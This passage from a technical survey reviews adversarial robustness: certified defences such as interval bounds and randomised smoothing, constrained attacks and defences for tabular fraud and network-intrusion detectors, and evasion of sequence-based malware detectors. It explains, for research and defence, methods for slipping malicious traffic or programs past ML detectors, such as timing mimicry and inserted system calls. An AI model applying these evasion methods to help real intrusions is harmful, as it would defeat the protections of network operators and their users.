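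More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations. They examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. Some clearly showed another class. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would also correctly classify every image the model got right. Three researchers are a small panel, but the result suggests that a budget of 8/255 is large enough to change what some of these small images show.

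### Attacks outside the training norm

A model that resists L∞ changes may still be vulnerable to changes measured by another norm, such as L2, because each norm's budget can allow changes that the other's forbids. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each lies between 0 and 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one of them by 0.5, about 16 times the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit but gives an L2 size of 1.74, which exceeds the L2 budget.

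*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models trained against L∞ attacks and found that letting the attacker choose the worst of several norms lowered robust accuracy by 23.5 points on average. This figure is only a rough guide, because the paper's supposed top ten leaves out the strongest models on RobustBench. The loss can be much larger when an attack changes images in a completely different way from the attacks used in training. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a model trained on images overlaid with coloured shapes had a clean accuracy of 96.22% but an accuracy below 3% against several other attacks.

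The defender can train the model on several kinds of attack, but each one adds to the computation required, and the model still has no protection against kinds that nobody thought of.

### Interval bound propagation

Adversarial training can miss a perturbation that PGD fails to find. Interval bound propagation avoids this by computing a range that contains every possible output. It starts with the range of each input feature, such as 0.3 to 0.7 for a value of 0.5 and a budget of 0.2, and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer. If a layer computes Wx + b and its input ranges have midpoints c and half-widths r, its output ranges have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, so any negative endpoint of a range becomes zero.

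If the lowest possible score of the correct class at the last layer is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted change to the input can alter the prediction. To train a network for this, the defender minimises the loss computed from the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible scores of the others.

The ranges are safe but often too wide, because the method treats values as independent even when they are not. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1. These errors build up over many layers, so the method may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Training for narrow ranges reduces the problem but limits what the network can learn.

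RobustBench lists one small network trained to be verifiable, using interval bounds together with tighter ones. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, its proven robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks because it does not analyse their layers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every feature of x.

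Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f gives this class. If p is above one half, g returns the same class for every change with an L2 size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A standard normal value lies below 2.33 with probability 99%, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The proof looks for the classifier that would be easiest to attack. Among all classifiers that give the top class with probability p around x, the one most sensitive to a particular change δ is linear, with its boundary at right angles to δ. Moving the input by δ then lowers the top class's probability to

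Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a change of size 1 lowers this probability from 0.99 to 0.63, and a change of size 1.16 lowers it to one half, where g might switch class. For every other classifier with the same p, the probability falls by no more than this. The bound is also tight, because no larger radius can be guaranteed if p is all we know about f.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. In their main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on its probability with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the system abstains. When 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, allowing for sampling error reduces the radius in the example by only about 0.02. But even if all of them agree, R cannot exceed about 3.8σ, so certifying a large radius requires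 a lot of noise or very many copies.

The noise level σ sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave a clean accuracy of 67%, and 49% of images were both correctly classified and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 3. The underlying classifier has to recognise noisy images, so the defender normally trains it with noise. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes an alternative, denoised smoothing, which removes the noise before passing the image to an existing classifier. This avoids training a classifier from scratch.

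Certifying an image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, using one graphics card from 2018. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can increase this share with changes slightly smaller than R that bring the top two classes close to a tie. The certificate rules out a wrong answer from g, but a system using a limited number of copies may still abstain.

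### Matching the permitted changes to the attacker

PGD training, interval bounds and smoothing all assume that the set of permitted changes matches what the attacker can do. A certificate makes this assumption easy to overlook, because the proof is correct even if the assumption is false.

If the set of perturbations is too small, the defence does not cover real attacks. An L2 radius of 0.5 is small for an ImageNet classifier, which usually receives about 150,000 colour values. A change of equal size to all of them stays within that radius only if it is less than about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Gaussian smoothing cannot prove robustness beyond its L2 ball without more information about the classifier. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions that use different noise for different features, which certify regions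 that are wider in some directions than in others.

A set that is too large makes the model give up accuracy to resist changes that no attacker can make, or changes that alter the true class. In network traffic, such a set can still leave out real attacks. In the earlier flow example, a ball of L2 radius 100 around the original flow would include the impossible record with only its mean raised, but not the real attack with every packet padded. Enlarging the ball to include the padding would add many more impossible records. A better defence would replace the ball with the set of valid records an attacker can reach. For packet sequences, it would also need certificates that cover inserted and deleted packets.

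## Robust training for tabular and flow data

Adversarial training for images searches a ball around each input for the worst perturbation. For a table or a network flow, the search can run over valid records instead:

min_θ E[ max_{x′ ∈ F(x), c(x, x′) ≤ B} L(θ, x′, y) ].

As before, F(x) is the feasible set of records, and B limits the cost c of the change. The outer minimisation is the same as for images, but the inner search is much harder because a gradient step usually breaks a constraint, and no small step leads from one category to another. It is also unclear whether searching only for feasible records is worth the extra effort, since training on infeasible ones might make a model nearly as robust.

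### Searching among valid records

One way to keep the search valid is to penalise broken rules. Constrained PGD (CPGD) subtracts a penalty from the loss that the attack tries to raise:

L(x′) = loss(x′, y) − Σ penalty(x′, ω).

The sum runs over the rules ω. Each penalty is zero if x′ obeys the rule, and otherwise measures how far x′ is from obeying it. The flow record with ten packets, 4,000 bytes and a mean of 430 could have a penalty of 300, because ten packets with that mean contain 4,300 bytes. But the two parts of the objective can conflict. Raising the mean makes the flow look benign but also raises the penalty, so the search may stall at a record that is neither valid nor misclassified.

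*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) improved on this with CAPGD, which repairs the record after every step. If a rule defines one feature by a formula of others, CAPGD overwrites that feature with the calculated value, so the total in the example becomes 4,300. It still uses the penalty for inequalities, such as the rule that the smallest packet is no larger than the largest. CAPGD also runs from two starting points, the original record and a random one nearby. It halves its step size if the loss rose in fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps or has stopped improving.

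The table shows some of the results for neural networks designed for tabular data. The datasets contain phishing web addresses (URL), loan applications (LCLD) and botnet traffic (CTU). Accuracy is the share of the critical class, such as phishing addresses or botnet flows, that the model detects. An attack that produces an invalid record counts as failed.

| Dataset and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD |
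|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 91.9% | 10.9% |
| URL, STG | 93.3% | 93.3% | 72.6% |
| LCLD, RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.2% |
| LCLD, STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 55.5% |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Testing with CPGD alone would have made nearly all these models appear robust. On the botnet data, which has 360 linear constraints, CAPGD found no successful adversarial examples against any of the five models.

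That apparent robustness disappeared under MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that searches without gradients. It combines and randomly changes a population of altered records, keeping the most promising. A random change can replace TCP with UDP in one move, which a gradient step cannot do. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) lists MOEVA's three objectives as a low predicted probability for the correct class, a small change to the record, and a low constraint penalty.

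CAPGD is 75 times faster than MOEVA, so the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. CAA lowered accuracy by up to 96.1 points more than CAPGD alone. Only the botnet models were accurate enough for a drop that large, so at least one of them was apparently perfectly robust to CAPGD but had almost no robustness to CAA. In an example from an earlier version, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), two gradient attacks produced valid adversarial examples for 17.3% and then another 15.1% of the records, and MOEVA then did so for a further 65.5%.

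### Filtering afterwards or constraining the search

A simpler test runs an ordinary attack and discards the invalid results. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much this changes the conclusions for fraud and credit-risk models. They compared four protocols with the same data, model and budget:

- A runs the attack without constraints.
- B runs the same attack and then removes invalid records.
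- C1 repairs the record after every step.
- C2 also freezes features that the attacker can't change, such as credit-bureau records.

The repair for loans uses the standard instalment formula. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% monthly interest has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If a step raises the loan to $11,000 and the instalment to $350, the repair sets the instalment to $365.36.

The table gives the results for an undefended neural network on the loan data, averaged over three runs. PR-AUC summarises how well a model ranks bad loans above good ones. A random ranking would score about 0.20 here, because 20% of the loans are bad.

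| Protocol | Valid records with a changed prediction | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 | 0.105 |
| B | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| C1 | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| C2 | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |

The model looks safe under protocol B only because the filter has removed nearly every altered record. Its PR-AUC is 0.306, compared with 0.308 without an attack. When the search itself includes the constraints, the attacker changes the prediction for roughly a tenth of the test records.

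Freezing features gave the attacker more successes mainly because it stopped the attack from breaking the remaining rules. The total number of changed predictions hardly moved. Under C1, 73.2% of them were on valid records, which implies a total of about 2,830. Under C2, there were 2,832, all on valid records.

On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments, freezing features had the opposite effect. It cut valid changed predictions from 93.7 to 4.3, because the model relied mainly on features outside the attacker's control.

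Even C2 leaves out some realistic attacks. The budget of 0.1 per feature rules out any change of category, so the test does not cover applicants who lie about the purpose of a loan.

The test may also count some changes that are not attacks. Overstating income doesn't change an applicant's likelihood of default, but an applicant who asks for a smaller loan may be a better risk. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of changing "employed" to "unemployed", which alters only one feature but can justify a different decision on the loan.

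### What adversarial training gains

Zeng and colleagues also compared defences under C2. The table shows the neural network's PR-AUC, including its score before any attack or defence. Input clipping resets any value more than three standard deviations from the mean to that limit.

| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, input clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
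| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Clipping was unlikely to work because the attack moves a numerical feature by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, which rarely pushes a typical value past the limit.

Adversarial training did well, though the results may overstate its robustness. On two of the datasets, the adversarially trained model scored higher under attack than the undefended model scored without an attack. Training on altered records may have improved the model in general. It may also have masked the gradients, so that a ten-step gradient attack no longer found the model's errors. Black-box attacks could have settled this, but the study ran them only on undefended models.

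TabularBench, a public benchmark from the group behind CAA, tests neural networks for tabular data more widely. It provides datasets with their constraints, attacks that stay within those constraints, and a leaderboard. It rejects adversarial examples that violate the constraints. The datasets include the loan, phishing and botnet data, as well as medical records and a malware dataset with 24,222 features.

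Djilani and colleagues reused its models and reported results for CAA on the loan data. STG, a network that learns which features to use, was the most robust model without a defence, at 52.6%. Adversarial training raised this to 81.5%, even though the training attack had a smaller budget (0.3) than the test attack (0.5). The undefended STG was at 55.5% under CAPGD alone, so adding MOEVA made little difference, and masked gradients are unlikely to explain STG's robustness.

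The 81.5% measures only the critical class, which here means loans that should be rejected, so a model that rejected every application would score 100%. The undefended STG caught 66.4% of these loans without an attack, so the adversarially trained model catches more of them under attack than the original did on clean data. It probably rejects more applications overall, including good ones. Without the false positive rate, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from robustness and how much from a stricter threshold.

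Attack research could provide better tests of such defences. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models and listed "defense awareness" among eight practical considerations. They argue that researchers should test attacks on both defended and undefended models, and adapt the attack to the defence.

### Whether training examples must be realistic

Generating valid examples during training takes a lot of computation. Ordinary PGD examples take less and should arguably work as well, because a model that classifies every point in a ball correctly also classifies the valid records in that ball correctly.

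This argument has two weaknesses. Adversarial training teaches the model only about the points that the attack finds, which may all be invalid. The model can also learn to recognise the errors that make those points invalid. For example, if it trains on flows labelled "attack" whose mean packet size has been raised without changing the total bytes, the easiest rule for it to learn is that a mismatch between the two indicates an attack. Real packets never produce this mismatch, so an attack flow with real padding still gets through.

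*On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects models against realistic attacks in text, botnet traffic and malware. On some tasks unrealistic examples protected a model as well as realistic ones, but on others they helped only a little.

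The *FraudBench* results offer some support for training on unrealistic examples. Its adversarial training used examples from CAPGD, and without repair, only about 0.1% of that attack's output on the loan data was valid. If the training examples were also unrepaired, then training on almost entirely invalid records tripled the model's PR-AUC against valid attacks. The paper's description of the training does not specify whether it included repair.

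Tafreshian and Zhang (2024), in *A Defensive Framework Against Adversarial Attacks*, take the opposite view. They warn that a model trained on unrealistic samples may overfit to synthetic data and do worse on real traffic. Their framework therefore alters only features an attacker can change. They report an average gain of 35% in detection accuracy over baseline models and a 12.5% reduction in false positives. However, the framework also rebalances the data, engineers new features and combines several models, so the overall gain does not show that realistic examples in particular help. They tested the framework on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, which have the flaws described earlier.

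Their rebalancing step may also create unrealistic flows. It uses SMOTE, which makes new records for rare classes by interpolating between existing ones. For example, the midpoint between a flow of 2 packets averaging 100 bytes and one of 10 packets averaging 400 bytes is a record with 6 packets, a mean of 250 bytes and a total of 2,100 bytes, but 6 packets averaging 250 bytes contain only 1,500 bytes.

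Flood provides stronger evidence that realism matters, although for a slightly different purpose. He trained a small network to detect denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on traffic from other sources. He described each flow by features of its first packets, such as their sizes, directions and the gaps between them, and by the time since the last flow between the same two addresses. He then wrote rules for regions of this feature space. One rule labels a flow malicious if it has a normal TCP handshake but unusually long gaps between packets. He used PGD to search these regions for flows that the network misclassified, and added them to the training data.

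| Training | F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | F1 on newly generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.558 | 0.562 |
| With examples from the rules | 0.911 | 0.952 |

For comparison, Flood trained the network with ordinary PGD in a small ball around each flow. This made it provably robust within those balls, but its F1 score on the test data was only 0.579. Training with the rules also helped against attacks missing from the training data. The only attacks in that data were denial-of-service attacks, but the network's F1 score on SSH password guessing rose from 0.446 to 0.887.

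These results are about adapting to new networks, so they don't prove that the ball-trained model would be weaker against a deliberate attacker. The rules also contain expert knowledge about how the attacks work, which ordinary PGD lacks, and much of the gain may come from that. Accuracy on the training data fell from above 0.99 to between 0.88 and 0.96, though Flood thinks overfitting probably explains the original figure.

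On this evidence, I would try ordinary adversarial examples first, because they are easy to generate, but judge the result only with valid attacks. If the model has learned the mistakes in its training examples, valid attacks will still evade it.

### Trees that expect their inputs to move

Many detectors for tabular data are tree ensembles, which have no useful gradients, so PGD training does not apply to them. A defender can instead change how each tree chooses its splits.

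*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposes choosing each split in a decision tree by its worst-case performance under attack. Suppose a training set has 100 attack flows and 100 benign flows, and an attacker can add 30 bytes to every packet. A split on mean packet size separates the flows perfectly, but 80 of the attack flows are within 30 bytes of the threshold. A split on the number of packets misclassifies 10 flows, and the attacker could move only 5 more across. Ordinary training selects the first split because it makes no errors on the original data. Robust splitting would select the second because it makes 15 errors in the worst case, compared with 80 for the first.

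The original method assumes that every feature can increase or decrease by the same amount. For traffic, the defender could consider only changes an attacker can make, such as padding that increases packet size. This would avoid rejecting good splits to guard against impossible changes. Checking one feature at a time would still miss links between features, because padding that moves mean packet size across a threshold also changes the total size.

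Tree models are harder to test properly than neural networks. Zeng and colleagues attacked XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, with two black-box methods. On a credit-card fraud dataset, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack, which tries random changes within a size limit, and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which traces the decision boundary. HopSkipJump searches for a small change but has no built-in limit on its size, so some of the gap may come from larger changes. Even so, a tree ensemble that withstands one black-box attack is not necessarily robust.

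### Limiting what the attacker can influence

The most certain defence is to use only features that the attacker can't change. Then f(x′) = f(x) for every record x′ in the feasible set, so no adversarial example exists. This guarantee requires no special training.

The drawback is lost accuracy, which depends on how much the model relies on features the attacker can control. The payments model in *FraudBench* relied mostly on features outside the attacker's control, so it might lose little, whereas the loan model relied heavily on what applicants report about themselves. Network detectors are usually closer to the loan model, because the attacker's packets determine most flow features. To limit this loss, Debicha's defence keeps the modifiable features but handles them in separate networks.

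An attacker can change some features, such as packet size, in only one direction. If the detector's attack score never falls as packet size rises, padding alone cannot help the attacker. But such a detector cannot learn that small packets are suspicious. If packets average 400 bytes in password-guessing flows and 450 in benign flows, it has to ignore that difference.

A defender can also turn constraints into extra features. For example, a new column could hold the total bytes minus the product of the packet count and the mean packet size, which is zero in every genuine flow. An attacker who fills in the table directly then has one more rule to satisfy, and a model can easily learn to treat a nonzero value as suspicious. The extra column doesn't help against an attacker who sends real packets, because the software computes it from those packets and gets zero.

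For outlier detectors, Ke He proposed feature space partition, which divides the feature space and models the parts separately. If normal traffic consists of short web requests and large backups, a single detector may also accept flows between the two, which an attacker can use to avoid detection. Separate models can fit each group more tightly, but they may also reject harmless traffic that belongs to neither, and an attacker can still closely imitate one of the groups.

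### Hierarchical classification

An attacker may find it easier to push a flow across a decision boundary when many are nearby. McCarthy, Ghadafi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against adversarial machine learning attacks using hierarchical learning*, therefore replaced a 25-class classifier with two layers. The first assigns a flow to a broad group, such as denial of service, and the second picks the specific attack within that group, so each decision has only a few possible answers.

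McCarthy and colleagues used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and created adversarial examples with JSMA on a substitute network. The attack changed about one feature per flow by a small amount to get the flow labelled "benign", and it succeeded on 90.25% of attack flows overall. Under attack, the ordinary classifier had an average F1 score of 0.33, and the two-layer version raised it to 0.61. They tried seven ways of grouping the classes, some chosen by people and others by clustering, and all seven helped.

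The paper concludes that the defended model performs about as well under attack as the original model did on unaltered flows. The averages don't support this, since the original scored 0.89 on those flows. Averaging the F1 score over all classes also gives confusion between two kinds of attack the same weight as calling an attack benign, although the second error matters much more to the operator.

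The test was also fairly easy for the defence. The substitute network had a single layer of 25 classes, so the adversarial examples were not designed for the hierarchy, and some of the gain may come from examples transferring less well between different designs. An adaptive attacker would train a two-layer substitute and target the first decision, because a flow placed in the benign group has already evaded detection.

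Changing one feature alone usually produces an impossible flow, and McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that future work should enforce the mathematical constraints. They also balanced the classes to 300 flows each before splitting the data into training and test sets. CIC-IDS2017 has only 11 Heartbleed flows, so copies or close variants of them must have ended up in both sets.

### Defending a model through its context

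A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on synthetic tables. The operator supplies a set of labelled records, called the context, along with the records to classify. The model uses the context to classify the other records without further training.

Djilani and colleagues found two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, very easy to attack. On the loan data, their robust accuracies under CAA were 8.5% and 10.2%. The attacker in these tests knew the model's weights and context.

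Their defence, adversarial in-context learning, applies the min-max idea to the context instead of the weights. It attacks the model, puts some of the altered records into the context with their correct labels, and repeats. This raised robust accuracy on the loan data from 9.9% to 41.2% and worked better than adversarial training of the weights. Updating a context is also much easier than retraining a large network. But an undefended STG reaches 52.6% on the same data, so a defender who expects attacks would do better with a specialised model. As with STG, accuracy on the critical class alone doesn't show how many good applications the defended model rejects.

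The models also have size limits that affect traffic data. They accept up to 500 features and, in these experiments, 10,000 context records. The botnet dataset was excluded because it has 756 features.

Foundation models may also make other systems easier to attack, because an attacker can quickly set one up as a substitute model with little data and no training. Djilani and colleagues found that adversarial examples made with these substitutes transferred to random forests and XGBoost, and to a lesser extent to neural networks for tables. This weakens any defence that relies on the attacker lacking a good substitute.

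### Certificates for traffic classifiers

BARS (2023) applies randomised smoothing to traffic classifiers. It learns to generate noise suited to the data and calculates a region around a flow's feature vector in which the smoothed classifier very probably gives the same answer. The guarantee covers only that region, which, like an L2 ball, can contain impossible records and leave out real attacks.

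Flood tried BARS on one of his denial-of-service detectors, whose features all lie between 0 and 1, and found that it did not calculate the regions correctly. The noise it generated mostly pushed features below 0, and once he clipped these values to the valid range, they no longer changed the model's output. BARS therefore reported radii well above 1, the full range of a feature. Flood notes that BARS works as intended in more general settings, but here its certificates were of little use for judging how far a valid flow could change.

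Instead, he tries to prove that the network obeys the rules he used in training. For each rule, a program called Marabou searches for a flow that meets the rule's conditions but gets the wrong label, and either finds one or proves that none exists. The proof doesn't rely on sampling, so it covers every flow that meets those conditions, however different it is from the training data. Before training with the rules, he could not prove any of them, even for a simple port-scan detector.

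Flood also found that the proven regions for denial of service contained 82.8% of the malicious test flows, while his rules for benign traffic covered only 2.2% of benign test flows. The proofs therefore give some assurance against missed attacks but almost none against false alarms.

These percentages are for unaltered flows, but an attacker can try to alter flows so that they fall outside the region. The rule for web floods applies when little time has passed since the last flow between the same two addresses. An attacker with one address can avoid it only by slowing down, which weakens the flood. An attacker with a thousand hijacked computers can leave much longer gaps between requests from each address while still sending the target as many requests in total.

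Marabou's counterexamples also show which changes work best for an attacker. Flood examined an SQL injection detector without adversarial training, and allowed the attacker only to delay packets, pad them or set two unimportant TCP flags. Delays were the most effective, padding needed much larger changes, and the flags alone never worked. The ranking applies only to that model, but a defender could use the same method to decide which features need more protection.

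Writing the rules takes expert work. Early versions often fail on impossible flows, such as one with a negative duration, so an expert has to inspect each counterexample and narrow the rule. Some rules needed more than 40 rounds of revision. If the expert wrongly dismisses a counterexample that an attacker could produce, the final proof will not cover it.

Larger networks also take much longer to verify. Proving one rule took 41 seconds for a network with about 44,000 parameters and nearly five and a half hours for one with 2.8 million. Flood's network is small, but it did better on new traffic than LUCID, a more complex detector that Marabou could not verify. LUCID scored about 0.54 on both test sets.

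## Defences for sequences of packets and events

A flow record summarises a connection in one row, but some detectors take the sequence of packet sizes, directions and time gaps as input. Others take the sequence of system calls that a program makes, or a stream of sensor readings. Using the order can help detect attacks that don't show up in totals and averages. It also gives the attacker new ways to change the input, most of which an Lp budget describes poorly.

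### What an attacker can do to a sequence

Sequences vary in length, so a model with a fixed input size must truncate long ones. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, give the example of a harmless 100 MB program with malicious code inserted near its end. A classifier that reads only the beginning receives the same input with or without the malicious code. It could read the whole file in windows and raise an alarm if any window looks malicious, but each window adds another chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 windows, independent errors and a false positive rate of 0.1% per window, 63% of harmless programs would set off an alarm.

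Many sequences also consist of discrete items, such as system calls, which an attacker cannot change slightly in the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter. The survey gives the example of replacing WriteFile with either ReadFile, which reads the file instead of writing to it, or RegSetValueEx, which also writes but to the Windows registry. It is not obvious which change is smaller, and either would probably break the program.

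Attackers can usually add packets or events to a sequence more easily than they can remove them. They can insert dummy packets, delay or pad real ones, and split a large packet into several. They can rarely delete anything, because an attack depends on its packets and a malicious program on its calls. A realistic threat model therefore lists the permitted operations and limits how often the attacker can use each one.

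### Edit distance

The edit distance between two sequences is the smallest number of operations that turns one into the other. Levenshtein distance, the most common version, allows insertions, deletions and substitutions of single items.

Suppose a flow has five packets, and the attacker inserts a 100-byte packet at the front.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size (bytes) | 80 | 1,500 | 60 | 900 | 200 | None |
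| Size after the insertion | 100 | 80 | 1,500 | 60 | 900 | 200 |
| Difference | 20 | 1,420 | 1,440 | 840 | 700 | None |

Inserting one packet gives an edit distance of 1, but it changes all five sizes when the sequences are compared position by position. The L∞ distance is 1,440 and the L2 distance is about 2,299. If packets hold at most 1,500 bytes, an L∞ budget that allows this insertion also allows almost any other five sizes, so it hardly limits the attacker.

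Edit distance ignores how much each packet changes, so padding a packet by one byte or by 1,000 bytes counts as one substitution. Padding all five packets by one byte gives an edit distance of 5, although the L2 size is only 2.2. Edit distance counts delays only if the sequence includes the gaps between packets, and re-timing a whole flow then gives a large distance because nearly every gap changes. A defence that covers a few inserted packets may therefore do nothing against an attacker who changes only the timing.

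### Attacks on timing

In *TANTRA*, Sharon, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe an attack that changes only the timing of packets, not their contents. It uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. The LSTM learns the time gaps between packets in benign traffic from the target network, and the attacker then sends the malicious packets with similar gaps.

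TANTRA was tested with eight attacks and three outlier detectors: an autoencoder, an isolation forest (which flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest), and KitNET, the set of small autoencoders inside Kitsune. All three use the same feature extractor, so the results are weak evidence about detectors that use other features. The table gives the average share of malicious traffic that each detector caught.

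| Detector | Original timing | Benign timing |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 61.11% | 1.55% |
| KitNET | 70.61% | 0.17% |
| Isolation forest | 51.87% | 4.48% |

In these tests the LSTM used the last three packets to choose each gap. When it used the last 150, the average detection rate fell to 0.10% across the nine attack-detector pairs that Sharon and colleagues report. They put TANTRA's overall success rate at 99.99%, but that figure includes traffic the detectors would have missed anyway. For example, the isolation forest caught only 1.47% of the traffic from one attack with its original timing.

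Most of the tests used recorded traffic. In the only live test, the attack adjusted to the network's replies as they arrived. That test covered one type of attack against KitNET, which detected none of it.

Sharon and colleagues consider an attack intact if its packets keep their contents, but a flood also depends on speed. One of their eight attacks is a flood of roughly 1.5 million packets in about four minutes, or around 6,200 per second. If benign timing limited the flood to 100 packets per second, it would take more than four hours and probably do no harm. Sharon and colleagues don't report how long the altered attacks took.

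TANTRA also needs a recording of benign traffic from the target network, which an outsider may not be able to get. This requirement may not protect defenders for long, because *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) proposes an attack on industrial networks that needs no such recording and shifts the packets as little as possible.

### Whether memory hides the model

Recurrent and stateful models might seem inherently hard to attack, because their response to a probe depends on earlier inputs, so the same packet can get different responses at different times. Discrete items also make gradient-based attacks harder, since they can't change by a small amount.

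In practice this hides little, because recurrent networks represent each item as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and have gradients with respect to those numbers. An attack by Papernot and colleagues computes this gradient, then picks the real item whose embedding lies closest to the direction the gradient indicates. *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) reports gradient-based attacks against an LSTM that detects malware from system calls. The attacks succeeded every time with full access to the model, and 99.99% of the time with a substitute model built from only 70 samples.

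Network detectors are also protected by accident, because an attacker can't compute gradients through the software that turns packets into features. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, got around this by using a substitute model and searching over changes to real packets. Their attack evaded the Kitsune detector more than 97% of the time in half of the cases they tried.

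Some attacks need no feedback from the connection they disguise. Sadeghzadeh, Shiravi and Jalili (2020), in *Adversarial Network Traffic*, computed universal perturbations, patterns that work on many inputs, and found that injecting a small one sharply reduced the performance of deep traffic classifiers. *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020) did something similar for the timing and size of live packets. It also adapted several defences from image classification and found them ineffective because they did not account for the constraints on traffic. TANTRA never queries the detector. Memory may still hinder an attacker who relies on repeated probes and has no data for a substitute, but none of these experiments tested that case.

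### Sequence squeezing

Feature squeezing compares a classifier's predictions on an image and on a simplified copy. Rosenberg and colleagues adapted the idea to discrete sequences, where blurring and fewer colours make no sense. Their method, sequence squeezing, simplifies the vocabulary instead:

1. Compute an embedding for each type of system call, so that calls which programs use in similar ways lie close together.
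2. Merge the two closest calls or groups, and repeat until half of the original 314 types remain.
3. Replace every call in a sequence with the representative of its group.
4. Classify the original and the simplified sequence with the same network, and flag the input if the two scores differ by more than a threshold.

The merged groups mostly made sense. For example, GetUserNameA and GetUserNameW, which are versions of one function for different text encodings, ended up in the same group. If an attacker adds calls that lower the "malicious" score to 0.3, and the simplified sequence scores 0.9, the difference of 0.6 is far above the threshold of 0.18, which was the largest difference on any training sequence.

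Rosenberg and colleagues compared this with five other kinds of defence. The attacks could only add calls, up to 93 in each window of 140. The table shows adversarial recall, the share of altered malware that the system either flagged or still classified as malicious. The white-box attacker knows the classifier but not the defence, and the black-box attacker has only a substitute model.

| Defence | Adaptive attack | White-box | Black-box | Clean accuracy |
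|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 91.81% |
| Sequence squeezing | 38.76% | 86.96% | 48.57% | 90.81% |
| Nearest training sequence | 11.68% | 88.78% | 56.12% | 87.85% |
| Nearest generated sequence | 13.18% | 50.49% | 57.38% | 64.55% |
| Ensemble reading different stretches | 22.72% | 86.27% | 56.79% | 92.27% |
| Adversarial signatures | 11.65% | 75.36% | 75.38% | 91.81% |
| Adversarial training | 11.16% | 48.32% | 12.39% | 91.81% |

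The two "nearest" methods are forms of purification. One classifies the most similar training sequence in place of the input, and the other uses the most similar of 400 sequences from a generative model. The generator was poor, and some of its output was a single call repeated. That explains the low clean accuracy and shows how much purification depends on a good model of normal data.

Adversarial signatures are runs of five calls that appear in known adversarial examples but never in benign training data. The defence flags any sequence that contains one. It gave the best result against the black-box attack, but recall fell to 11.65% against an adaptive attacker that checked each added call to avoid creating a signature.

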